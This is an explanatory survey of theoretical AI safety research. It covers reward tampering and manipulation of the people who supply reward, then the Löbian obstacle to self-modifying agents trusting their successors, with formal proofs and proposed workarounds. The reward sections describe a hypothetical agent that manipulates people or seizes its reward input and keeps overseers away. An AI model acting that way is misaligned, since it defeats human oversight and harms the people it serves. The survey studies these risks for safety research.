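If the greenhouse program got better results after each of three processor upgrades, its model can predict a gain from a fourth without simulating the faster program. Hibbard compares this to the relationship between how many moves ahead a chess program searches and its rating, which lets people estimate a stronger program's rating before they build it. Like Self-AIXI, the agent looks only one action ahead and relies on a forecast for the rest. Because that forecast is based on past results, it may be unreliable for a rewrite so large that it has no precedent.

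### Protecting the source of the reward

If the utility function measures how much people value the world, the agent may find that the easiest way to increase utility is to change the people. Hutter had already discussed whether AIXI might manipulate or threaten the humans who reward it.

Hibbard first considers two simple rules. Under the first, the agent judges each step by people's values at that step. This lets it keep up with changes in what people want, but it could raise its score by making them easier to please. Under the second, the agent judges everything by people's values at one particular step, and moves that step forward from time to time. The agent then gains nothing by changing people, but it might try to delete the rule that moves the step forward, because its choices assume that the step is fixed.

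He therefore keeps the first rule and adds a test. Let $pv_t(i, i-1, n)$ be the value of events from step $i$ to step $t$, calculated as before but judged by people as they are at step $n$. The people are simulations in the model that the agent had at step $i-1$, just before it acted. The test uses the difference

$$\delta_t(i-1, n) = pv_t(i, i-1, n) - pv_t(i, i-1, i-1).$$

Both terms are ratings of the same events under the same model, so any difference between them comes from a change in the people. For example, if the growers would have rated a season at 0.4 before the program's action but rate it at 0.9 afterwards, $\delta$ is 0.5. An action that fails the test gets a value of 0 in the agent's record.

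Hibbard gives three versions of the test. The strictest forbids an increase at any later step. A milder one requires only that the differences add up to no more than zero. The last applies the same limit after multiplying each difference by the number of steps since the action, counting the first as 1, so later steps carry more weight. Differences of $-0.3$, $0$ and $+0.2$ would pass the milder test, since they add up to $-0.1$, but fail the other two.

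The method assumes that the agent can accurately simulate people's judgements before and after it has influenced them, and that it will generalise correctly from past actions to new ones. If the agent has never manipulated anybody, its record contains no examples of manipulation with a value of 0 to learn from. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the model would prevent future corruption, and suggests estimating the probability instead. The strictest test may also block harmless influence, such as helping growers to appreciate a new variety of tomato, because this also makes them easier to please.

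### Treating reward as evidence

Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe another approach, Daniel Dewey's proposal for "value learners", which start out not knowing what people want and learn it from whatever the designers specify as evidence. Value reinforcement learning, a design from 2016, uses the reward signal as that evidence. The agent infers a utility function from the reward instead of trying to accumulate reward.

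This alone doesn't prevent tampering. Suppose the greenhouse program has grown many small tomatoes and assigns equal probability to the grower wanting a heavy harvest and wanting large fruit. The tomatoes have a utility of 1 if the grower wants weight and 0 if the grower wants size, so their expected utility is 0.5. If the program types in a reward of 1 and treats this as evidence, it becomes certain that the grower wants weight, and the expected utility rises to 1.

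The design rules this out with a constraint on actions. The agent has two forecasts of the reward, one from its beliefs about the goal, $C$, and one from its experience of how rewards arrive, $B$. It may take only actions for which the two agree. Honest reporting passes, because both forecasts give a reward of 1 a probability of one half. Typing in the figure fails, because experience predicts a reward of 1 with certainty. When the forecasts agree in a state $s$,

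$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\,u(s) = \sum_u C(u)\,u(s),$$

so the agent can't expect the evidence to move its beliefs towards an easier goal. The designers don't have to list the forbidden actions, which is a real advantage. But the constraint works only if the agent foresees what an action will do to the signal, and it doesn't help if the grower's figures were misleading from the start.

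Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose a simpler rule for an agent that could rewrite the code that calculates its reward. The agent evaluates every possible future with the current version of that code, just as a realistic agent uses its current utility function. The rule doesn't stop the agent from leaving the code intact and feeding it false inputs.

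### Would an advanced agent intervene in its reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that we should expect a sufficiently advanced agent to tamper with its reward if it has to learn its goal from data. Suppose a grower types in a high figure after every good harvest. The agent could hypothesize that the harvest earns the reward or that the typed figure does. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, because the agent only ever receives the figure, but the agent can test the first by changing the figure after a bad harvest. Once it has seen that the figure determines its reward, it has a reason to take control of the keyboard and keep the grower away from it.

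The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses and understands when an experiment's benefits outweigh its downsides. It also assumes that the agent has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended, and that the experiment has little downside. Finally, the agent's actions must be varied enough to make intervention possible, and it must be able to outwit people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the assumption about varied actions fails for a program that can perform only restricted ones, but that internet access could change this. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

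The assumption about bias is the easiest to dispute. Both hypotheses fit the data, so the weight the agent gives each one depends on its prior, which designers can influence to some extent. But the argument only requires the agent to find the keyboard hypothesis plausible enough to try an experiment that takes few resources, even if it favours the other hypothesis at first.

Another objection is that a trained system may not aim at reward, a question covered in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. AIXI maximises reward by definition, but in ordinary machine learning the training process uses reward to adjust a network, and the resulting network may pursue something else that went along with reward during training. The argument of Cohen and colleagues therefore applies most directly to agents that plan explicitly for reward. A trained network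 that pursued something else might leave the keyboard alone, though its goal could still be harmful.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, along with their concerns about each. The options include agents that plan only for the short term, agents that imitate people, and agents that avoid risk. Another is quantilization, in which an agent chooses at random among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best one.

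Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, had earlier described a variant of AIXI that learns not to seek power. It explores with a human mentor's help, relies on the mentor less and less, and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Given a further formal assumption, which they examined experimentally, it eventually learns that intervening in the outside world has no effect on its reward. The designers have to make this true, for instance by settling each reward before anything outside could influence it. An agent that hasn't yet learned this may still try to intervene.

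## Why is it hard for an agent to trust a successor that reasons as it does?

Even with a good goal and reliable sensors, the greenhouse program could do harm by building a bad successor. One safeguard is to require it to prove that every action, including switching on version 2, is safe before taking it. Version 2 would follow the same rule and use the same axioms. The designers would accept this because they already trusted the axioms when they built version 1. But version 1 cannot use the designers' argument to approve version 2.

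Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The obstacle is named after a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955.

### The tiling agent

An agent design "tiles" if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, so that one follows another like identical tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent reasons in a formal system $F$. It takes an action only after proving in $F$ that the action is safe, meaning that it will either achieve the agent's goal or change nothing important.

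Switching on version 2 is safe only if everything version 2 does is safe. If version 2 could only open the vents, close them or ring a bell, version 1 could check each action. But a successor is most useful when it finds actions that the old program would have missed. A chess program that could predict every move of a stronger program would already play as well as that program. Version 1 therefore has to approve version 2 without knowing what it will do. Reasoning about a successor in this way is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares want an agent's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent than the agent.

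The designers have the same problem on a larger scale. They cannot inspect version 1,000,000, because version 999,999 will write it, perhaps using principles that nobody has discovered yet. They would like to argue that it will be safe because every version builds only safe successors. Version 1 needs the same kind of argument:

1. Version 2 takes an action only if it has proved in $F$ that the action is safe.
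2. Whatever $F$ proves safe is safe.
3. Therefore every action that version 2 takes is safe.

Version 1 can establish the first line by reading version 2's code. The argument fails at the second line, the claim that $F$ is sound, at least about safety.

### Löb's theorem

Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement "$F$ proves $\varphi$". This is itself a statement that $F$ can express, because a proof is a finite string that a program can check. Löb's theorem says that for every statement $\varphi$,

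$$\text{if } F \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } F \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

The statement $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ means that if $F$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. According to Löb's theorem, $F$ can prove this statement only when it can also prove $\varphi$ itself, although one might expect a good system to prove it for every $\varphi$.

The proof uses three facts about any formal system with enough arithmetic:

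- **(a)** If $F$ proves $\varphi$, then $F$ also proves $\Box\varphi$, because it can reproduce the check of the proof.
- **(b)** $F$ proves that if $\Box(\varphi \rightarrow \psi)$ and $\Box\varphi$ are true, so is $\Box\psi$.
- **(c)** $F$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \Box\Box\varphi$, which is fact (a) stated inside $F$.

It also uses a self-referential statement $L$, constructed in the same way as Gödel's $G$, for which $F$ proves

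$$L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow \varphi).$$

$L$ amounts to "if $F$ proves this statement, then $\varphi$". Now suppose that $F$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Then:

1. $F$ proves $L \rightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow \varphi)$, which is one half of the equivalence above.
2. By (a) and (b), $F$ proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box(\Box L \rightarrow \varphi)$.
3. By (b) again, $F$ proves $\Box L \rightarrow (\Box\Box L \rightarrow \Box\varphi)$.
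4. By (c), $F$ proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box\Box L$. Together with step 3, this gives $\Box L \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
5. By the assumption that $F$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, it also proves $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$.
6. By the other half of the equivalence, $F$ proves $L$.
7. By (a), $F$ proves $\Box L$.
8. From steps 5 and 7, $F$ proves $\varphi$.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which $\varphi$ is $0 = 1$. Since $0 = 1$ is false, $\Box(0=1) \rightarrow 0=1$ means that $F$ doesn't prove $0=1$, which is to say that $F$ is consistent. If $F$ proves its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it also proves $0 = 1$, so it is inconsistent.

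### Why version 1 cannot approve version 2

Write $\mathrm{Safe}(a)$ for "action $a$ is safe". The second line of version 1's argument requires $F$ to prove

$$\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(a) \rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

If the agent can prove the missing line, then by Löb's theorem $F$ proves $\mathrm{Safe}(a)$ for every action $a$, including heating the greenhouse to 104 degrees, and the agent's rule no longer protects anyone. If it can't prove the line, it can't use the argument to approve version 2.

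The designers could try to add the line as an axiom. The axiom would have to be about the enlarged system that contains it, since version 2 would use that system too. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such an axiom can be written, using the same kind of self-reference that lets a program print its own text. But Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged system as well, so the new axiom makes it inconsistent.

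This happens even if version 2 is an exact copy of version 1, or a copy with a faster sorting routine. Version 1's designers relied on the soundness of $F$ when they decided that version 1 was safe, but version 1 can't rely on it in the same way when it judges version 2. Rice's theorem is not the cause, since version 1 has to judge only one program, whose rule it understands completely.

The obstacle blocks only this general argument. Version 1 can still approve a successor if it can prove by other means that each of the successor's possible actions is safe, as with the program that could only operate the vents and ring a bell.

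### Successors with weaker axioms

The simplest solution is to give each successor weaker axioms than its predecessor. Let $T_0$ be a system that the designers trust, such as Peano arithmetic. $T_1$ consists of $T_0$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. $T_2$ adds the same kind of axioms about $T_1$, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because no system in the series has axioms stating that its own proofs are sound.

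An agent that uses $T_5$ can prove that whatever $T_4$ proves safe is safe, so it can approve a successor that uses $T_4$. If the first agent starts with these five levels of trust, the generations run as follows:

| Generation | Axioms | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T_5$ | One that uses $T_4$ |
| 2 | $T_4$ | One that uses $T_3$ |
| 3 | $T_3$ | One that uses $T_2$ |
| 4 | $T_2$ | One that uses $T_1$ |
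| 5 | $T_1$ | One that uses $T_0$ |
| 6 | $T_0$ | None, by this argument |

The agent can rewrite itself five times. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that starts with $T_7$ and can rewrite itself seven times, but they don't find this a satisfactory solution. Starting at a higher level allows more rewrites, but still only a finite number. The designers could begin with a system that justifies trust in every $T_n$ at once, but its successor would have to use a particular one, such as $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$, which again limits the number of rewrites left. Logicians can extend the series beyond all the finite levels, but every descent through the extended series still ends after finitely many steps.

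Weaker axioms also make the successors worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new heads after each cut. The player eventually wins with any strategy. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. $T_1$ can prove it for all heights, because it can show that Peano arithmetic has a proof for each height and that these proofs are right. Generation 5 could therefore prove that every program that plays the game will eventually stop, but generation 6, its supposed improvement, could not.

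### The procrastination paradox

The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, shows that an agent can also go wrong when its reasoning lets it trust itself.

In Fallenstein and Soares's version, an agent's only goal is to press a button at some point, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting changes neither its code nor its situation. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that a later version of itself will press it. It concludes that the goal will be achieved either way, so it waits. At the next step it faces the same choice and reasons the same way, so it never presses the button.

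In the formal version, pressing is the agent's default action and has a utility of 1. The agent may wait if it proves that waiting has at least the same utility. The utility of waiting depends on what the next version does:

- If the next version presses the button, the utility is 1.
- If the next version waits, it must have proved that waiting has a utility of at least 1. An agent that trusts this proof concludes that the utility really is at least 1.

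The agent wrongly concludes that waiting is as good as pressing in both cases. Each version relies on the next one's proof, so no version ever presses the button.

By Löb's theorem, a formal system that allows this reasoning is inconsistent, so it isn't surprising that it proves something false. But Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal argument doesn't depend on the details of formal proof, only on the agent trusting its successor's reasoning enough. Variants of the paradox also affected two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, one of which, by Paul Christiano and others, used probabilities instead of proofs.

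An agent that can't trust itself avoids the paradox. If it reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it can't use this argument to prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore suggest seeing the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox. The agent with five levels of trust also avoids it, because it may wait five times but the sixth generation has to press the button. A solution to the obstacle must let an agent approve a good successor without also letting it put off its task forever.

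### Does the obstacle reach the Gödel machine?

A Gödel machine also acts on proof, but it has to prove that a rewrite is better than continuing to search, not that the rewrite is safe. Fallenstein and Soares studied a simplified machine that makes a similar comparison. It has a default action $d$ and a component that suggests alternatives. The machine takes a suggested action only if it comes with a valid proof that the action is worth at least as much as $d$. The machine checks these proofs, so the component doesn't have to be trustworthy.

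Suppose that the suggestion is to install a successor of the same kind. The successor will receive some input $o$ and choose an action $\pi(o)$, which may differ from its own default action $d'(o)$. Leaving out a term for outside interference with the machine, the proof has to establish that

$$\sum_{o} P(o)\,U(o, \pi(o)) \;\ge\; \sum_{o} P(o)\,U(o, d'(o)) \;\ge\; U(d),$$

where $P(o)$ is the probability of each input and $U$ is expected utility. The sum on the left is the value of installing the successor. The sum in the middle is what the successor would achieve if it always took its default action.

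The second inequality is about the environment and the two default actions. Suppose the old default is worth 0.60 and the new one 0.65, and the machine can prove this. The first inequality is that the successor's actual choices are at least as good as its default. By reading the code, the machine can prove that the successor departs from its default only when it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. To conclude that the alternative is at least as good, the machine has to assume that the successor's proofs are sound, a step that Löb's theorem blocks if both use the same axioms.

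Schmidhuber's target theorem has the same weak point, because the value of switching, on its left-hand side, includes the value of later rewrites. In the earlier example, a faster subroutine helped the machine find rewrite B sooner, which is an advantage only if B is good. The old machine hasn't found B yet. It may be able to prove that the new machine will install B only after proving a target theorem for it, but it can't use the general argument to conclude that B will be good.

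Fallenstein and Soares find a second problem on the right-hand side, the utility of continuing to search with the present software. By Gödel's second theorem, the machine can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the searcher could prove a target theorem for any program, and it might happen to pick the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that switching is strictly better than continuing.

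A limited lifetime could in principle solve this problem, because the machine can only complete proofs shorter than some length $N$. For each statement $\varphi$, $F$ can prove that if $\varphi$ has a proof shorter than $N$, then $\varphi$ is true. If such a proof exists, $F$ proves $\varphi$, and the conditional follows. If none exists, $F$ can prove that by checking every string shorter than $N$, and the conditional again follows. But this check would take far longer than the machine's lifetime, so the approach would help only if someone found a much shorter argument.

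Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but it doesn't require the machine to prove this. His reply to the worry about destructive later rewrites explains why the machine would reject a rewrite it couldn't justify, but not how it could prove that a successor's future rewrites will be good. On his view, a successor blocked by Löb's theorem would be one more improvement the machine has to ignore.

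Therefore, the obstacle may mean that the optimality theorem applies to few rewrites, but it doesn't refute the theorem. It also gives a reason to doubt Schmidhuber's expectation that the machine will usually keep its proof searcher. If a rewrite replaces the searcher with a program that only presses a lever, the old machine doesn't have to trust any future proofs, because the new program won't produce any. A rewrite that keeps the searcher may be more valuable but harder to justify.

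### Does it matter in practice?

Benja Fallenstein defended the research in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. She thought a realistic AI would need something like formal proof to check its own rewrites, because there might be billions of them, though she didn't expect it to prove that its actions would have good results in the physical world.

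Small risks add up when a system rewrites itself many times. A billion rewrites have at least a 99% chance of all preserving the system's goal if each has a risk of failure below one in 100 billion. If each rewrite had an independent risk of one in a million, about a thousand would be expected to fail, and the chance of no failure would be practically zero. Fallenstein argued that experiments can't provide the necessary confidence, because an early rewrite may have to work as intended after the system has become far more capable, and nobody can simulate that system in advance. A proof can cover such cases by showing how the program would behave on an ideal computer. Engineers could then use error correction and probabilistic reasoning to deal with faulty hardware.

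Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, said he would start with martingales, a tool from probability theory, instead of logic. They can limit the total risk over a very long period, even with some randomness at every step, by making failures tend to occur together. In the earlier example, 1,000 rewrites with independent risks of 0.1% had only about a 37% chance of all resting on sound proofs. If the only risk is instead a 0.1% chance that one shared axiom is false, that chance rises to 99.9%.

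Fallenstein agreed that this method allows somewhat larger risks at some steps, but said most steps would still need extremely high confidence. That seems right for errors that each rewrite can introduce, such as a mistake about what new code does. It is less convincing for doubts about the axioms, which all the rewrites share.

Critics also point out that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem. In MIRI's interview, Fallenstein replied that people have never changed the basic design of their brains, so their experience is weak evidence about a system that repeatedly changes its own basic design. Her interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, added that people's goals change quite often.

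Another objection comes from program analysis. Engineers routinely prove facts about software, even though no method works for every program, partly by writing programs that are easy to analyse. An agent could design a successor whose possible behaviour fits a simple model with finitely many states, and then check every state. This would work for some successors. Defenders reply that such methods establish what a particular program does, whereas version 1 has to know that version 2 will reason correctly about a version 3 that doesn't exist yet. Checking every state is also much harder if version 2 can learn new facts and write new code.

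Whether a rewrite requires near-certainty depends on how much people can still correct. If engineers review each version and can return to an earlier one, a rewrite with a one-in-a-million risk may be acceptable. Fallenstein was concerned with a system that rewrites itself far beyond the point where people could understand or stop it. The case for requiring near-certainty is much stronger for such a system, although formal proof may not be the only way to get enough confidence.

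An agent that reasons with probabilities may not need to prove that its axioms are sound. It could be 99.9% confident in a successor's reasoning and approve the successor if the expected gain outweighs the risk. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoners, but add that he didn't prove that such agents would approve successors like themselves. Fallenstein had warned that similar problems of self-reference affect simple forms of probabilistic reasoning, and the procrastination paradox in Christiano's system is an example. Even if a probabilistic agent avoids Löb's theorem, it still needs a good reason to be 99.9% confident.

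## What ways round this obstacle have been found?

No proposal yet lets a practical agent fully trust an equally strong successor, and each gives up something different. Some keep formal proofs but weaken what an agent may conclude from them. Others replace certainty with probability, or analyse when an agent that maximises expected utility would leave its own future choices alone.

### A series that never runs out

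Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two constructions in the paper that introduced the obstacle. One replaces the descending series of axiom systems with an endless one. System $S_0$ has an axiom that the proofs of $S_1$ are sound, $S_1$ has the same kind of axiom about $S_2$, and so on, but no system has such an axiom about its own proofs.

This simple version fails. Adding 1 to every index turns any proof in $S_0$ into a proof in $S_1$, so $S_0$ can prove that $S_1$ proves whatever $S_0$ proves. $S_0$ also proves that whatever $S_1$ proves is true, so it proves the same about its own theorems. By Löb's theorem, $S_0$ is then inconsistent.

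The repair makes each axiom conditional: if the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory, then whatever $S_{n+1}$ proves is true. $S_0$ can check this condition for any particular $n$ by decoding $n$, so each generation can trust the next. But $S_0$ can't prove the condition for all $n$ at once, so it can't shift all its proofs up by one. The whole series is then consistent if set theory is.

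$S_0$ can prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every $n$. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some $n$, which implies that set theory is inconsistent. An agent built on $S_0$ could approve successors forever, but it would hold a belief that nearly every mathematician thinks is false.

### Parametric polymorphism

Their other construction, parametric polymorphism, uses a single system $T_\kappa$ for every generation. The symbol $\kappa$ stands for a natural number that the axioms never specify. For every statement $\varphi$, the system has the axiom

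$$\kappa > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \big(\Box\varphi(\kappa) \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa-1)\big),$$

where $\Box$ means "$T_\kappa$ proves". If $T_\kappa$ proves something about $\kappa$, the agent may conclude the same thing about $\kappa - 1$, as long as $\kappa$ isn't zero. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the conclusion is slightly weaker than the statement proved.

The system is consistent because its axioms are true whatever number $\kappa$ is, which can be shown by induction. If $\kappa$ is 0, they are vacuously true. Suppose they are true when $\kappa$ is $n$. Then everything $T_\kappa$ proves is also true when $\kappa$ is $n$. When $\kappa$ is $n+1$, the axioms require only that proved statements hold for $\kappa - 1$, which is $n$, so they are true again.

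In a simplified greenhouse, each version takes one action and then hands over to the next. A version may act only if it proves that the temperature will stay below 40 degrees for $\kappa$ more steps. Version 1 reasons as follows:

1. Version 2 will act only with a proof in $T_\kappa$ that the greenhouse is safe for $\kappa$ steps after the handover.
2. If $\kappa > 0$, the greenhouse really is safe for $\kappa - 1$ steps after the handover.
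3. The handover itself takes one step and is harmless, which makes $\kappa$ safe steps in total.
4. If $\kappa = 0$, there is nothing to prove.

Version 1 can therefore approve version 2, and version 2 can approve version 3 in the same way. Since the axioms are true for every value of $\kappa$, the designers can also conclude that the greenhouse is safe for any number of steps, provided that the other axioms about the greenhouse are true.

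The construction also blocks the procrastination paradox, at least if the goal is to press the button within $\kappa$ steps. The agent can't rule out $\kappa = 0$, in which case waiting would miss the deadline. It therefore can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button.

A comment on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out that the agent never learns how large $\kappa$ is and can always approve another successor, so no later generation discovers that it has to stop. But the agent also can't prove that $\kappa$ is at least 1, so it can't conclude without reservation that a successor's theorem is true. It is hard to say what such an agent believes about the world, since $\kappa$ doesn't measure anything in the world.

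In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar implemented a related method, model polymorphism, in the proof assistant HOL4, a program that checks proofs line by line. HOL4 uses higher-order logic, which can express general statements about sets and functions. It can't prove its own logic sound, so they added the assumption that there is an infinity large enough to contain a model of the entire logic. With this assumption, HOL4 can accept a statement because the original logic proves it. To cover a program that keeps replacing itself, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of such infinities.

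This work shows that software can carry out this kind of reasoning, which the earlier work did only on paper. It doesn't supply the agent, and somebody still has to find the proofs. The guarantee also now depends on assumptions about infinity that are stronger than those ordinary mathematics needs.

### Weakening the criterion for action

A tempting shortcut is to keep the axioms and relax the rule for acting. Suppose an action counts as acceptable if it is safe, or if the system proves that it is acceptable:

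$$\mathrm{Acc}(a) \leftrightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(a) \lor \Box\,\mathrm{Acc}(a).$$

Version 1 can now approve version 2, because a proof that an action is acceptable makes it acceptable by definition. But this definition gives $\Box\,\mathrm{Acc}(a) \rightarrow \mathrm{Acc}(a)$. By Löb's theorem, the system proves every action acceptable, including heating the greenhouse to 104 degrees.

*Working through a small tiling result* relaxes the rule more carefully. Instead of proving safety directly, the program proves that safety proofs will exist in the future. This is enough for a basic case of tiling, though the method will be brittle, according to the post. The designers still have to infer actual safety from the existence of a proof on the program's behalf.

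In 2013 the logician Nik Weaver responded to the obstacle by adding a predicate, "assertible", to Peano arithmetic. It is meant to capture what a rational agent may legitimately claim. He showed that any such system that is sound about arithmetic in effect verifies its own soundness, and used this to resolve several paradoxes about agents who may act only under exact conditions. His logic does not assume that every statement is either assertible or not. For example, the system can prove that the sentence "This sentence is not assertible" is false, but it can't prove that the sentence is not assertible. It can only prove that if the sentence were assertible, a contradiction would be assertible too.

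Weaver's result assumes a sound system, so an agent that doubts its own system's soundness can't use it to settle that doubt. An agent that acts on assertibility also needs a reason to think that assertibly safe actions are safe. Logic doesn't provide one, and adding an axiom that everything assertible is true would bring back the old paradoxes.

Sergei Artemov's proposal concerns Gödel's second theorem itself. Since 2019 he has argued that the formula logicians use for consistency, "for every $x$, $x$ is not a proof of a contradiction", is stronger than consistency requires. He would replace it with an infinite list of statements, one for each proof. Any given proof contains only finitely many formulas, so their complexity has a limit. Peano arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to any fixed level of complexity, so it can show that every line of that proof is true and that the proof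 does not end in $0 = 1$. A single procedure does this for all proofs.

This may or may not rescue the philosophical project of proving mathematics consistent, but it doesn't help version 1. Peano arithmetic can prove that it proves every statement on Artemov's list. Concluding from this that every statement on the list is true requires the missing assumption that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. Version 1 could likewise accept any proof of safety that version 2 showed it, but not all of them in advance. The designers could keep version 1 running to check version 2's proofs, but then they could never replace the checker with a better one on the same terms.

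### Probabilities that are almost exact

According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, much of the progress on these constructions came from a workshop in November 2012, where Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined them with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. In 2013 the same four proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements and can refer to those probabilities.

The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't define truth for its own language. If it could, it could state "This sentence is false". Christiano and colleagues asked whether a system could at least have nearly correct beliefs about its own probabilities. Their reflection principle covers every statement $\varphi$ and all fractions $a$ and $b$:

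$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1.$$

If the system gives a statement a probability of 0.7, the system is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and even between 0.6999 and 0.7001. But it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

That small gap prevents a contradiction. Let $G$ be the statement "The probability of $G$ is less than 1". If $P(G)$ were less than 1, the principle would make the system certain of this. It would then be certain of $G$, so $P(G)$ would be 1. Therefore $P(G)$ is 1, so the system is certain that $P(G)$ is less than 1. It is wrong about this, but it is also certain that $P(G)$ is greater than 0.99, greater than 0.9999, and so on. Its error is smaller than any positive fraction, and the principle never gives it the exact value of $P(G)$, which would contradict its belief.

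Christiano and colleagues proved that for any consistent set of axioms, some assignment of probabilities satisfies this principle. Their proof doesn't show how to calculate these probabilities, and no program could compute them exactly. The principle also describes a set of beliefs, not an agent. It wasn't clear at the time how much of the principle the system could itself believe.

### Logical induction

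A limit on computing power would not remove the obstacle by itself, because Löb's theorem can be extended to reasoners with limited resources (Critch, 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*). A realistic agent therefore needs a theory of what to believe about calculations it hasn't finished.

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed such a theory, logical induction, in 2016. Older arguments for probability theory imagine a bookmaker offering bets. If someone's beliefs break the laws of probability, the bookmaker can offer them bets that they will accept but that together are sure to lose them money. But a bookmaker with more computing power can do this to anybody, by finishing a hard calculation before they do. As Demski and colleagues explain, logical induction therefore requires only that a reasoner not be *easy* to exploit.

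Each day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to a finite number of mathematical statements by setting a price between 0 and 1 for a share in each. A share pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A trader is any strategy for buying and selling shares that a program can calculate efficiently. The inductor must set prices so that no trader can keep its possible losses below some fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit. If prices kept following a pattern of errors that an efficient program could detect, some trader would profit from it forever, so every such pattern must eventually disappear.

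Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this criterion, and derived a form of self-trust. Leaving out some technical details, it says that on day $n$, for a later day $m$,

$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p,$$

up to an error that vanishes as $n$ grows. Suppose the inductor can't yet tell whether a long calculation will give an even number. If it supposes that its future self will be more than 90% confident that the number is even, then it should be about 90% confident itself, without knowing how its future self will reach that view. The exact theorem blurs the threshold $p$ slightly, for the same reason that Christiano's principle leaves a small gap.

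This comes close to what version 1 lacked. But the guarantee covers only beliefs and holds only in the long run, which is not enough for acting safely. A trader who notices one terrible mistake makes only a limited profit from it, so the criterion allows the inductor to make that mistake. A greenhouse program might not be able to recover from a single mistake about a rewrite.

A logical inductor also learns little about actions it never takes. If the program never lets the temperature reach 60 degrees, it never tests its forecast for that temperature, and no trader can collect on a bet about it. This limitation matters most for rewrites, which an agent may be able to try only once.

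Sam Eisenstat nevertheless obtained a limited tiling result. His agent chooses between two actions at every step and estimates their utility with a logical inductor. Under certain assumptions, it learns to trust its own choices at least as much as any efficiently computable sequence of actions that might replace them. The result covers only a fixed number of steps, because each additional step of trust depends on another approximate equality, and the agent can't be sure that a growing number of these will all hold at once. It also covers only replacements that the agent can calculate in advance. The proof fails for programs that react to their surroundings or to the agent's own beliefs, which are the successors an agent would most want to build.

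### Leaving one's future choices alone

Demski and colleagues drop the requirement of proof and instead define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity. They sketch theorems about updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for \$10. After tails, it pays the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying, so under most decision theories it should refuse. Before the toss, however, a commitment to pay was worth $0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 10 = 45$ dollars. An agent that would refuse therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it pays. An updateless agent pays without needing the rewrite.

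UDT 1.1, one of the theory's two versions, chooses an entire policy at once. The first theorem is that it never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, provided that utility depends only on how the agent effectively behaves. An environment that gave an agent less utility for being written in one programming language instead of another would break this condition. The one-line proof is that for every policy with self-modification, there is one without it that behaves identically. But the theorem hardly involves trust, because the agent settles every future choice in a single calculation. It doesn't cover a successor that finds actions its predecessor would have missed.

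UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time. For an observation $o$, it takes

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\, E_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big),$$

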